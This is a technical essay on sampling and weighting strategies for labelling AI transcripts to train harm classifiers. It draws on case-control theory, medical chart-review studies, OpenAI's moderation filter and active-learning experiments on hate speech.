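A labelled transcript contributes information about the coefficients in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of being harmful. A transcript with a 50% chance of being harmful therefore adds the most information, and one that is almost certainly harmless adds very little. Since p(1 − p) is never larger than p, its total over a sample cannot exceed the expected number of harmful transcripts, however many harmless ones the team adds.

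Suppose a sample contains 57 harmful and 1,943 harmless transcripts, and a certain phrase occurs in half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. The phrase's coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and its variance is approximately the sum of one over each of the four counts:

1/28.5 + 1/28.5 + 1/194.3 + 1/1,748.7 ≈ 0.076

Over 90% of this comes from the two harmful counts. Doubling the number of harmless transcripts would reduce the standard error by 2%, while doubling the number of harmful ones would reduce it by 27%.

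Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, make the same point about data with a thousand or a million negative examples for each positive one. Many of the negatives are redundant, and the number of positives largely determines the statistical noise. They add that a negative example that resembles the positives is often more useful than an obvious one. This is another advantage of labelling flagged transcripts. In the even split, about 943 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts are false alarms, and the classifier can learn from them what harmless transcripts with suspicious features look like.

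Tan and Heagerty connect the precision of the coefficients to the AUC of the finished classifier. They assume that its scores follow a normal distribution among both harmful and harmless transcripts, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and variances σ₁² and σ₀². The AUC is then

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They also assume that a logistic regression produces the scores, that its coefficients are nearly unbiased, and that the features have the same covariance in both classes. Errors in the coefficients add noise to the scores, which increases the variances without moving the means further apart, so the AUC falls. King and Zeng (2001), whom they cite, had found that rare outcomes make logistic coefficients more variable. Enrichment should therefore raise the AUC, as it did in Tan and Heagerty's simulations.

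The theorem's claim that AUC is inversely proportional to the noise from estimating the coefficients is too strong, because the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts would overlap even with perfect coefficients. If perfect coefficients would give an AUC of 0.90 and estimation errors increase the total variance by half, the AUC is about 0.85. Halving the variance from those errors raises it only to 0.87.

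The derivation also treats the coefficient errors as if they varied from one transcript to the next, although a trained classifier applies the same coefficients to every transcript. With one feature, this gives the wrong answer, because any positive coefficient puts the transcripts in the same order and the AUC doesn't depend on how precise the estimate is. With many features, errors change the features' relative importance and therefore the order. The theorem is best read as an argument that more precise coefficients tend to improve ranking, but it can't be used to predict the size of the improvement.

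### When selection preserves what the classifier should learn

A classifier estimates the probability of harm given the features it sees. Enrichment doesn't change this probability if selection depends only on those features. Suppose a team flags transcripts that contain certain keywords, and the classifier reads the same text. Transcripts with identical text are either all flagged or all unflagged, so they have the same chance of selection whether or not a rater would call them harmful. Transcripts with the keywords make up a larger share of the sample than of the traffic, but any given text is equally likely to be harmful in both.

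A flag based on outside information can change that relation. Suppose the classifier sees the same features in a large group of transcripts, 2% of which are harmful. Users report 30% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The team labels one in ten reported transcripts and one in a thousand unreported ones. A harmful transcript then has about a 3.1% chance of being labelled, and a harmless one about 0.2%. About 24% of the group's labelled transcripts are harmful, so a classifier that sees only the text will learn to estimate the group's probability of harm as 24% instead of 2%.

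If this inflation were the same for every kind of transcript, the ranking would not change. But users may be much less likely to report a model that flatters their delusions than one that insults them. Suppose another group of transcripts is also 2% harmful, but users report only 1% of the harmful ones, the same rate as for harmless ones. The classifier will correctly estimate a 2% chance of harm for this group but rank it far below the first group, though both are equally likely to be harmful. Selecting transcripts by user reports can therefore train a classifier to miss the kinds of harm that users rarely report.

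The same thing can happen with a text-based flag if the flag is based on more text than the classifier receives. For example, if a keyword search covers the whole conversation but the classifier receives only the final reply, the flag contains information that isn't in the classifier's input.

Tan and Heagerty's remedy is to include the flag as a feature. Their models shrink or drop weak features, so they exempted the flag to keep it in. This isn't always possible. A user report arrives after the model's reply, so a classifier that has to check the reply before the user sees it cannot use the report. In a dissertation, Tan discusses this problem for medical codes that doctors enter after a diagnosis. Tan recommends leaving such a flag out of the model when including it would make no scientific sense, and says the necessary statistical adjustments need more research. One option is inverse-probability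 weighting, which in the user-report example means giving reported transcripts a weight of 10 and unreported ones a weight of 1,000.

Even when the relation between features and outcome is intact, some models will not learn it correctly from an enriched sample. Tan and Heagerty, following earlier work by Zadrozny, note that in large samples logistic regression depends only on this relation, while decision trees and some Bayesian classifiers also depend on the mix of features. This holds for logistic regression only if its formula can represent the true relation. If it can't, the model will make errors somewhere, and training on an enriched sample tends to make it fit flagged transcripts well at the expense of the rest. In the even split, flagged transcripts make up half of the sample but only about 1% of the traffic.

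### Selecting on the label itself

A safety team can use case-control sampling only on transcripts that are already labeled. For example, it could keep every harmful transcript from an old random sample and discard most of the harmless ones.

Let a(1) be the probability of keeping a harmful transcript and a(0) the probability of keeping a harmless one. If f(x) is the logarithm of the odds of harm for a transcript with features x, Fithian and Hastie use Bayes' rule to show that the log-odds in the selected sample are

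g(x) = f(x) + b, where b = log( a(1) / a(0) )

All log-odds rise by the same amount, b, so if the logistic model is correctly specified, only its intercept changes. Subtracting b from the intercept recovers the right probabilities.

Suppose 0.1% of transcripts are harmful, and a team keeps just enough harmless transcripts to match the number of harmful ones. It then keeps harmless transcripts at 1/999 of the rate for harmful ones, so it has to divide the model's predicted odds by 999. A predicted 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 99% becomes 9%, and only a prediction of 99.9% becomes 50%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of transcripts, but any decision based on the uncorrected probabilities would be badly wrong.

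The same correction would be a mistake for a sample enriched with a text-based flag. In the even split, flagging multiplies the sample's overall odds of harm by 29, but 5.7% of flagged transcripts are harmful both in the sample and in the traffic. Dividing the odds by 29 would reduce the correct 5.7% to 0.2%. The correction also fails when a team combines harmful transcripts found by a flag with random harmless ones, because those harmful transcripts are not a random sample of all harm. Tan and Heagerty suggest using enrichment to get a good ranking, then calibrating the probabilities separately with a method such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to observed outcomes. The labels used for calibration have to represent the traffic, with weighting if necessary.

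If the logistic model is misspecified, case-control sampling can change more than the intercept. Fithian and Hastie give a made-up example in which half the population eats oatmeal and 10% has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk from 2% to about 37% for people with a family history, but lowers it from 0.7% to almost zero for everyone else. A model with one coefficient for oatmeal cannot represent both effects.

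When this model is fitted to the whole population, oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4, because people with a family history have most of the disease. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the risk for people with neither a family history nor an oatmeal habit appears to be 24% instead of 0.7%. People without a family history now have much more influence on the fit, and oatmeal appears to reduce the odds by more than half. Subtracting b from the intercept does not fix this. A word that signals danger in one kind of conversation and safety in another could cause the same error in a simple text classifier.

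### Weighting the training examples

In the oatmeal example, a model trained with inverse-probability weights on a large enough sample would give essentially the same answer as one trained on the whole population, even though the model's formula is wrong. Weighting also corrects for flags based on outside information, which makes it attractive for a classifier that will run on all traffic.

Weighting increases variance, and when harm is rare the increase can be very large. Suppose an even-split sample, with weights of about 10.6 for flagged transcripts and 989 for unflagged ones, contains 57 flagged harmful transcripts and one unflagged one. That single transcript carries 62% of the total weight of the harmful examples. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only about 2.6 for these 58 examples. The classifier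 will therefore depend heavily on the peculiarities of one transcript. In the two thirds of samples with no unflagged harm, weighting instead pushes the classifier strongly toward treating unflagged transcripts as harmless. Capping the weights would reduce these problems but bring back some of the bias.

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) show in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* that weighting can be wasteful even without such extreme weights. Their surrogate is a model that predicts the labels. They compare unbiased schemes, which use inverse-probability weights, with biased schemes that use other weights or none.

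For ordinary linear regression, Kolossov and colleagues prove that the error of the best unbiased scheme can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of an unweighted scheme. In one of their examples, the factor is over 30. When fitting a line, points far from the centre determine the slope most precisely, so it makes sense to select more of them, but inverse-probability weights then reduce their influence. They also prove that, for a broad class of correctly specified models, some biased scheme beats every unbiased one when the team labels a small enough fraction of the data.

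These results hold only if the selected sample and the full population have the same best-fitting model. If they don't, as in the oatmeal example, training without weights gives the wrong model, and collecting more labels won't fix it. Whether to use weights depends on whether misspecification or variance is the bigger problem. With 57 harmful examples and weights that differ by a factor of 93, variance is a serious concern for a classifier that uses the same text as the flag. Leaving out the weights is much riskier if selection used information outside that text.

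Kolossov and colleagues tested their methods by training logistic regression to detect whether images from a car's camera showed another car. Unweighted selection often beat weighted selection, and training on a well-chosen 40% of the 34,345 images could match or beat training on all of them. A surrogate trained on 1,472 images guided the selection about as well as one trained on ten times as many. But when they selected less than 30% of the images, strongly favoring the most uncertain ones worked much worse than mildly favoring them. About 31% of the images were in the smaller class, so the experiment is weak evidence about classes as rare as 0.1%.

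Fithian and Hastie's local case-control sampling avoids much of the trade-off, but only for data that already have labels. It starts with a rough pilot model that estimates each transcript's probability of harm. It then keeps each transcript with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. A harmless transcript that the pilot scores at 0.1% has a 0.1% chance of staying in the sample, and one scored at 40% has a 40% chance. A harmful transcript scored at 2% has a 98% chance. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the remaining transcripts and adds the pilot's coefficients to the fitted ones.

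If the model is correctly specified and the pilot is good and independent of the data, the coefficients have exactly twice the variance of those fitted to the full data, even if the selected sample is a tiny fraction of it. With a sample about three times as large, the variance is only 20% higher than with the full data. Unlike ordinary case-control sampling, the method also converges to the population's best-fitting model when the model is misspecified, provided the pilot does too. Because the method needs every label in advance, it reduces computing time but not human labelling.

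### Weighting in deep networks

Weighting may have little lasting effect when the classifier is a neural network, as many are. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights strongly affected the networks' decisions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights made matching predictions about as often as networks trained with the same class weights from different random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences had the same meaning.

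When a model is too simple to fit every training example, the weights influence which errors it makes. A large network can fit every training example, so the weights have no such influence on it. Earlier theory had shown that long training of linear networks leads to a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal explanation of Byrd and Lipton's results, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

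Some training choices restore part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that weights mattered more with L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A team that gives one transcript a weight of 989 therefore cannot assume it will affect the network as much as 989 transcripts would.

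Stopping training early also preserves some of the weights' effect, and developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data. It is uncertain how far these results apply to classifiers built from today's much larger models. A team that relies on weights to undo enrichment can train the same network with and without them and compare the two versions on a random sample of traffic. If the predictions hardly differ, the weights are not correcting the enrichment, and the team would have to change which transcripts it labels or recalibrate the scores afterwards.

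## Simulations and medical-record studies of flag-guided labelling

More harmful examples should help a classifier rank transcripts, but the theory doesn't reliably predict how many labels a team would save. Tan and Heagerty measured the saving in simulated medical records and then in real radiology reports. Later studies have proposed other ways to choose charts for review, though several aim to estimate an association rather than train a classifier.

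### A simulation with two flags

Tan and Heagerty generated sets of 100,000 records in which either 5% or 10% were cases. Each record had 250 yes-or-no features, which stood for words that a report might contain. As in real text, a few words were very common and most were rare. Only 30 were related to the outcome. The 20 most common words were fairly weak predictors. Ten others, which were about as frequent as the outcome, were stronger, and each multiplied the odds of being a case by about 2.7.

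The simulation used the two flags compared earlier, which have almost the same AUC but specificities of 95% and 66%. For a range of sample sizes, Tan and Heagerty drew one random sample, one split evenly between flagged and unflagged records, and one with three flagged records for each unflagged one. They trained a logistic regression on each sample and measured its AUC on 10,000 randomly chosen held-out records. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times and averaged the results.

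With 250 features and few cases, ordinary logistic regression tends to fit noise, so Tan and Heagerty used two variants that penalize large coefficients. Lasso drops weak features by setting their coefficients to zero, while ridge shrinks all the coefficients but keeps every feature. No classifier could reach an AUC above about 0.90. The table shows how many labels lasso needed to reach an AUC of 0.85 at 5% prevalence, and the average number of cases in such a sample, calculated from the flag's sensitivity and specificity.

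| Sample | Labels needed | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 150 |
| Specific flag, even split | 1,500 | 246 |
| Specific flag, three flagged per unflagged | 1,000 | 230 |
| Less specific flag, even split | 2,500 | 150 |
| Less specific flag, three flagged per unflagged | 2,000 | 154 |

The specific flag reduced the number of labels by a half or two thirds, and the less specific flag by a sixth or a third. The pattern was similar at 10% prevalence, but the reductions were smaller because random samples already contained more cases.

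The less specific flag saved about as many labels as expected from the case counts, since the classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 with about 150 cases in all of the flag's samples, as it did in the random sample. With the specific flag, the classifier needed at least 230 cases, probably because non-cases were starting to run short. The sample of 1,000 contains about 770 non-cases, compared with 2,850 in the random sample, and a rare word occurs in only a few dozen of those 770.

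A word that occurs in 5% of non-cases and 12.5% of cases is about as predictive as the stronger words in the simulation. Summing the reciprocals of the four counts, as before, gives its coefficient a variance of about 0.068 in the random sample of 3,000 and 0.067 in the enriched sample of 1,000. The variances are nearly equal because the enriched sample's 80 extra cases only make up for its having fewer non-cases.

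In the million-transcript example, harmless transcripts would not run short, because even the evenly split sample is only 2.9% harmful. The reduction in labels might therefore be closer to the 28-fold increase in harmful examples. This is an extrapolation, because Tan and Heagerty simulated no outcomes rarer than 5% and left rarer ones for future work.

The saving also depended on the model. At 5% prevalence, ridge needed at least 4,000 labels to reach 0.85 with random sampling, compared with about 2,500 when the specific flag guided the sampling. With the less specific flag, it needed almost as many labels as with random sampling. A team that switches training methods can't assume the saving will stay the same.

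The simulation favored enrichment by generating every outcome from a single equation, which made a given word equally strong evidence in flagged and unflagged records. A classifier trained mostly on flagged cases could therefore recognize unflagged ones too. The classifier reached 0.85 even though the enriched sample of 1,000 would contain only about eight cases that the flag had missed. If the records of those cases had contained different words from the flagged ones, the classifier would have learned very little from so few examples.

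### Copying the cases

One way to handle rare cases without labelling more records is to copy the cases you already have. Tan and Heagerty tested this by taking a random sample and repeating its cases until they were as numerous as the non-cases. In a sample of 3,000 with 150 cases, each case would appear 19 times.

Copying gave inconsistent results with lasso and sometimes made the classifier worse. With ridge, copying was always worse than leaving the sample unchanged. Tan and Heagerty suggest that copying increases the bias that ridge introduces by design, without adding information that would reduce the variance.

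Their use of cross-validation to choose the penalty's strength may also have contributed. Cross-validation repeatedly trains the classifier on nine tenths of the sample and tests it on the rest. If copies of one case end up in both parts, the classifier is tested on cases it has already seen, and a penalty that is too weak can look like the best choice. Splitting the data before copying examples avoids this problem.

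### Vertebral fractures in radiology reports

The real data came from LIRE, a trial of how the content of spine-imaging reports affects later treatment, with 178,333 patients. Patients were flagged if they had at least one of 26 diagnosis codes for vertebral fracture recorded within 90 days of entering the study, and 3.8% were flagged. Two clinicians independently read the reports of each selected patient.

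Tan and Heagerty assembled two sets of 500 patients. The test set was representative of the whole group, and 10% of its patients had fractures. Half the patients in the training set were flagged, and 47% had fractures. They trained lasso on the flag and the words in the reports, giving more weight to words that few reports contained. To see how much the results varied, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of each size by sampling patients from the training set with replacement. The table gives the average AUC on the test set, with 95% intervals in brackets.

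| Sample | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.68 (0.50 to 0.90) | 0.74 (0.50 to 0.92) | 0.83 (0.50 to 0.92) |
| Even split by flag | 0.76 (0.63 to 0.88) | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.91) | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) |

The difference was largest at 250 labels, where the enriched samples gave an AUC of 0.86 and the random ones 0.74. On average, 250 enriched labels did better than 500 random ones.

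At 250 labels, the upper limits of the intervals are almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.91, so a lucky random sample could train a classifier about as good as a lucky enriched sample could. But the lower limit for random sampling is 0.50 at every sample size, which is no better than guessing. In some of these samples, lasso probably discarded every feature and gave all patients the same score. Much of the benefit of enrichment in this study therefore seems to have come from avoiding useless classifiers.

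Some of the advantage of enrichment in this comparison may come from the random samples repeating patients more often. Tan and Heagerty needed their one true random sample for testing, so they imitated random sampling by drawing fewer flagged patients from the enriched set. An imitation random sample of 500 needs about 481 unflagged draws, but that set had only 250 unflagged patients, so many appear several times. On average the sample would contain about 230 different patients, compared with about 316 in an enriched sample of the same size. At 250 labels the figures are about 164 and 197.

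The test set also contained only about 50 fractures, so an AUC of 0.86 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way. The published intervals don't include this error because they reflect only the variation between training samples. The difference between the two designs is less uncertain than either AUC alone, since both were tested on the same patients. A test set of 500 would be of little use for rarer conditions. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease with 2% prevalence, where 500 random charts contain about ten cases. If an algorithm finds nine of the ten, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 99.5%.

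### Choosing charts to estimate an association

Medical researchers often review charts for a different purpose, such as finding out whether a treatment raises the risk of relapse. Relying on diagnosis codes alone can bias the answer, for instance if treated patients visit the hospital more often and so have more complete records.

Liu, Chubak and colleagues (2022), in *SAT*, proposed reviewing charts in two waves. The first wave uses Tan and Heagerty's surrogate-guided sampling to find enough cases. The second selects the charts expected to most reduce the total variance of the model's coefficients. In simulations and in records of breast cancer survivors, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated association and, when the surrogate was reasonably accurate, raised the share of cases among the reviewed charts. Liu and colleagues judged the method by the association estimate,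 so their result is at most indirect evidence about classifiers.

Marks-Anglin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Surrogate-Assisted Sampling for Cost-Efficient Validation of Electronic Health Record Outcomes*, worked out the best selection probabilities for this kind of problem. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease given the characteristics in the model, and pₛ the probability once the surrogate is also known. The chance of reviewing a chart should be proportional to

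√(pₛ − 2pₛp + p²) × ‖M⁻¹x‖

The second factor measures how strongly a patient with characteristics x can influence the coefficients (the matrix M summarizes the information in the whole dataset). The expression under the square root is the expected squared difference between the patient's true label and p, so the formula favours charts whose labels are likely to be far from p.

Suppose the model gives each of two patients a 1% chance of disease. One has a diagnosis code, which raises the chance to 30%, and the other has no code, which lowers it to 0.5%. The first factor is 0.54 for the patient with the code and 0.07 for the patient without it, so if their characteristics are otherwise the same, the patient with the code is almost eight times as likely to be reviewed. If the surrogate adds no information, pₛ equals p and the factor becomes √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation that Neyman allocation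 uses.

A simpler method treats the surrogate as the true label. In this example, it would make the patient with the code 99 times as likely to be selected. Marks-Anglin and colleagues found that their weights did better than this method when the surrogate was inaccurate. Their weights require estimates of p and pₛ, so they start with a pilot wave split evenly between charts with and without the surrogate.

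More precise coefficients tend to improve a classifier's ranking, so these methods might also help with training. But *Two-phase stratified sampling and analysis for predicting binary outcomes* warns that a design chosen to estimate associations can make a prediction model worse. It recommends oversampling cases and people whose predicted risk under a preliminary model is extreme. That advice applies when the outcome is already known and some predictors are expensive to collect. For a safety team, the outcome is what is expensive to collect, and the team can't oversample harmful transcripts before raters have identified them.

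A more elaborate design sometimes doesn't improve even the estimate it targets. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) found that simple random sampling often performed about as well as Neyman allocation. One would expect this when the strata have similar spreads.

### Choosing charts to train a classifier

In *Optimal sampling for positive only electronic health record data*, Lee and colleagues choose the training sample that minimizes a classifier's mean squared error. Their method allows for a misspecified model and can use "positive-only" information, meaning a surrogate that has no false positives but may miss cases. For example, if surgeons perform an operation only for one disease, every patient who has had the operation has the disease, but a patient who hasn't had it may still have the disease.

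With such a surrogate, clinicians have little reason to confirm cases that are already certain, so the labelling budget can go to patients whose status is unknown. Flags for harmful transcripts are rarely this reliable. In the million-transcript example, 94% of flagged transcripts are false alarms, and raters have to read them to find the 6% that are harmful. A team could use positive-only methods for a narrow flag, such as an exact match to text that raters have already judged harmful, but those matches would add few new kinds of example.

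Wang, Hurst and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage for Computable Phenotype Development*, choose charts without using any flag, aiming to include every kind of patient. They group similar patients into clusters and draw the same number of charts from each. They repeat this many times and keep the sample that best covers all the patients. To measure coverage, they add up the distances from every patient to the nearest reviewed patient, or to the fifth or tenth nearest.

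In simulations with 10,000 patients and 120 reviewed charts, coverage sampling made no difference when there were no subgroups or when all subgroups were the same size, but it helped when some were small. With one subgroup containing 10% of patients and three containing 30% each, the average AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. In the other two scenarios with small subgroups, it rose by 0.03 to 0.04. Both the larger and the small subgroups benefited.

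The gain was less clear in real records. Wang and colleagues wanted to identify which of 7,743 patients with positive COVID-19 tests at three hospitals had been admitted because of the disease. A specialist labelled 100 charts chosen for coverage and 100 chosen at random. On a separate set of 441 patients, the classifier trained on the coverage sample had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.726 for the one trained on the random sample. The coverage sample included 24 young adults, compared with 11 in the random sample, and the AUC for that age group was 0.87 rather than 0.79. Neither difference in AUC was statistically significant.

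Earlier research had found that up to 38% of patients who tested positive were in hospital for another reason, so both classes were common and the study did not test a rare outcome. Coverage sampling does not by itself find more harmful transcripts. If harm is spread evenly across the clusters, 2,000 labels will still yield about two harmful examples, and the number will rise only if harm is concentrated in small clusters.

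The two methods could be combined. The company in the example has 10,590 flagged transcripts and labels only 1,000. Spreading those labels across topic clusters would stop one common type of false alarm, or one common type of harm, from taking up most of them. But picking the best of many candidate samples makes it hard to calculate each transcript's selection probability, which inverse-probability weighting requires. Drawing a single random sample from each cluster would avoid that problem.

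### Long transcripts and fine-tuned language models

The expected number of harmful examples in an enriched sample depends only on the prevalence, the flag and the allocation, so the same calculation applies to AI transcripts. The saving in labels may not carry over, because it depends on how quickly a classifier learns from those examples, and all the classifiers in these studies learned from a modest number of fixed features.

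Today's safety classifiers are often fine-tuned language models, which have already learned a lot about language before training on labelled transcripts. They don't have to learn from 150 cases that two words have similar meanings, so they may need fewer harmful examples to reach a given accuracy. The difference between 57 examples and 570 could therefore matter less than it would for lasso, though the difference between 2 and 57 probably still matters a lot. None of these medical-record studies fine-tuned a language model on samples chosen in different ways, so their results can't confirm this.

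Some details don't transfer either. In the fracture study, Tan and Heagerty dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 5% of reports. If a harm occurred in only 0.1% of transcripts, that rule would remove most of the words that distinguish it. Fine-tuning also has no obvious equivalent of exempting the flag from a penalty. A team could add the flag's value to the language model's input, but the model might not use it.

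Long transcripts can also be flagged by mistake more often. Suppose a flag checks each message separately, wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless messages, and marks the whole transcript if it fires once. If the errors are independent, it will flag 1% of harmless transcripts with ten messages and 9.5% of those with a hundred. The flagged stratum will then contain a disproportionate number of long transcripts, which take raters longer to read. Halving the number of labels could therefore reduce rating hours by much less than half, so a team with long transcripts should compare designs by reading time. It could also stratify by length as well as by flag.

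When prevalence is very low, a classifier can have a high AUC even though most of the transcripts it flags are harmless. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a classifier with an AUC of 0.96 can catch 80% of harmful transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 1.6% of the transcripts it flags would be harmful. An improvement in AUC from 0.74 to 0.86 is large for a study of fractures, but a classifier with either AUC would overwhelm a safety team with false alarms.

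These studies differ most from the transcript problem in how many of the cases missed by the flag get labelled. In Tan and Heagerty's simulation, an even split of 1,500 labels with the specific flag would include about 24 such cases, and the fracture training set probably had about 20 or more. The classifier could learn from these what unflagged cases look like. In the million-transcript example, the even split contains on average 0.4 harmful transcripts that the flag missed, so the classifier would usually have to recognize unflagged harm without having seen an example of it.

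## Experiments on classifiers for harmful text

Tan and Heagerty's classifiers learned from word counts, and at least one record in twenty was a case. Experiments on abusive and hateful text are closer to a safety team's problem because they use fine-tuned neural networks and sometimes much rarer classes. Most use active learning, in which a team repeatedly retrains a classifier and uses its scores to choose what to label next. The classifier then serves as its own flag. It can improve with each round, but the text it finds depends on what raters have already labelled.

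### OpenAI's moderation filter in 2022

OpenAI's 2022 filter scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for three severe subcategories. To choose training data for it, Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the sample with the latest version of the filter.

Three selection rules then ran in parallel. The first picked at random from all scored samples, so that part of the training data would still resemble the traffic. The second picked at random from samples that scored above a threshold in some category, which amounts to sampling a flagged stratum. The third, uncertainty sampling, picked the samples with scores closest to 0.5.

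OpenAI pooled the results and reweighted them to make the final selection more varied. It grouped the samples by metadata and set each group's sampling weight in proportion to the square root of its sample count. A group with 10,000 samples would have ten times the weight of a group with 100, instead of a hundred times. The team also changed the mix of rules over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

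To test this process, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained the filter, scored 500,000 production samples, selected about 2,000 for labelling and added those to the training set. They ran the three rounds once with the mixture of rules and once with random selection, and evaluated both on the same set of about 5,500 production samples. The table shows how much of each kind of content the two methods found.

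| Category | Random selection | Mixture of rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Any of these | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

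Over three rounds, these rates amount to about 40 hateful threats from the mixture and 2 from random selection. The 22-fold ratio is very uncertain, because one more or one fewer threat in the random sample would change it a lot. The finding that random selection turned up almost no threats is much more certain.

Even with this much enrichment, some subcategories remained scarce after several rounds, so OpenAI gave a language model the few examples it had, asked for more like them and sent the results to raters. OpenAI's first self-harm examples had also come from a model, because public datasets contained so few. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee et al., 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, treats writing new examples as an established alternative to selecting existing ones.

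Markov and colleagues measure the filter's quality by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks items at random scores about the share of items that are harmful, so AUPRC is a much stricter measure than AUC when harm is rare. Their plots by category and round show that the mixture improved AUPRC more than random selection did in every category, and they report gains of up to tenfold for rare ones.

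AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so a tenfold gain is possible only where the comparison filter scored 0.1 or less. The filter must therefore have been nearly useless in the categories with the largest gains. This is plausible for a filter trained mostly on public data. In another experiment in the same paper, a filter trained on about 160,000 public and synthetic examples had an AUPRC of only 0.09 for self-harm on production traffic.

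Adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised that figure to 0.62. It also raised the AUPRC from 0.09 to 0.44 for graphic violence, from 0.57 to 0.85 for hateful threats and from 0.55 to 0.84 for hate in general. The gains were smaller for violence (0.53 to 0.64) and harassment (0.33 to 0.45). Labels from real traffic can clearly be valuable, but without a comparison with 60,000 random production samples, we can't tell how much of the gain came from how OpenAI chose the samples.

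The validation set is a weak point in the three-round comparison. If OpenAI drew its 5,500 samples at random, they would contain about two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm, and moving one of them in the ranking could change the AUPRC greatly. If OpenAI enriched the set, the AUPRC would be higher than on real traffic, because precision rises with prevalence.

Markov and colleagues also didn't test the three rules separately. Sampling above a threshold is the rule most like an ordinary flag, but the gain could have come mostly from uncertainty sampling or from combining the two. More recent work suggests that the choice of rule matters.

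### Starting from one kind of hate

The first classifier in active learning learns only from the examples the team has already found. In October 2026, Silcock and Löwe tested what happens when those examples cover only part of the target class. They compared random sampling with eight active-learning strategies. Each started from 100 labelled texts and added 100 more in each of ten rounds, for 1,100 labels in total. They ran every combination 25 times with DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

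The harder of the two tasks was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of about 39,000 social media comments. A comment counted only if its average hate score was high enough and all its annotators agreed that it targeted a religion. The starting set contained 50 of these comments, all about Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. The classifier had to learn about hate against Jews, Christians and five other groups from the comments it selected.

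The easier task used news articles. The target class combined world news and sport, which together made up 1% of the articles, but the 50 starting examples included only world news.

The table gives the results after 1,100 labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Strategy | What it selects | Recall, other religions | Recall, Muslims | F1, hate speech | F1, news |
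|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anything, with equal probability | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | Scores nearest 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| BALD | Predictions that vary most when parts of the network are off | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | Texts farthest from any labelled text | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| BADGE | A varied set of uncertain texts | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
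| CAL | Texts that resemble labelled ones but have different predictions | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| DAL | Texts least like the labelled set | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 1 | As DAL, with half from each predicted class | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 2 | As DAL, from a pool with equal predicted classes | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Least confidence is the standard form of uncertainty sampling. A classifier trained on examples selected this way recognized 2% of the hateful comments about other religions, compared with 17% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning (DAL).

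If the first training set covers only a narrow range of harm, the classifier's scores can keep later samples narrow too. Suppose all the hateful comments in that set target Muslims, and the classifier gives an antisemitic comment a 2% chance of being hateful. Uncertainty sampling selects comments with scores near 50%, so it skips this one and picks more borderline comments about Muslims. Raters label those, and the next classifier, trained on their labels, still gives the antisemitic comment a 2% chance. Selecting the highest-scoring comments would miss it too. Random sampling ignores the scores, so it will sometimes select such comments, but only about as often as they occur.

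The counts only partly fit this explanation. Hate against other religions made up 64% of the hateful comments still available, but only 39% of the 69 that least-confidence sampling selected. That is still about 27 examples of the missing kinds of hate, roughly four times the seven or so that random sampling should find. Yet the classifier trained with least-confidence sampling recognized fewer comments of those kinds.

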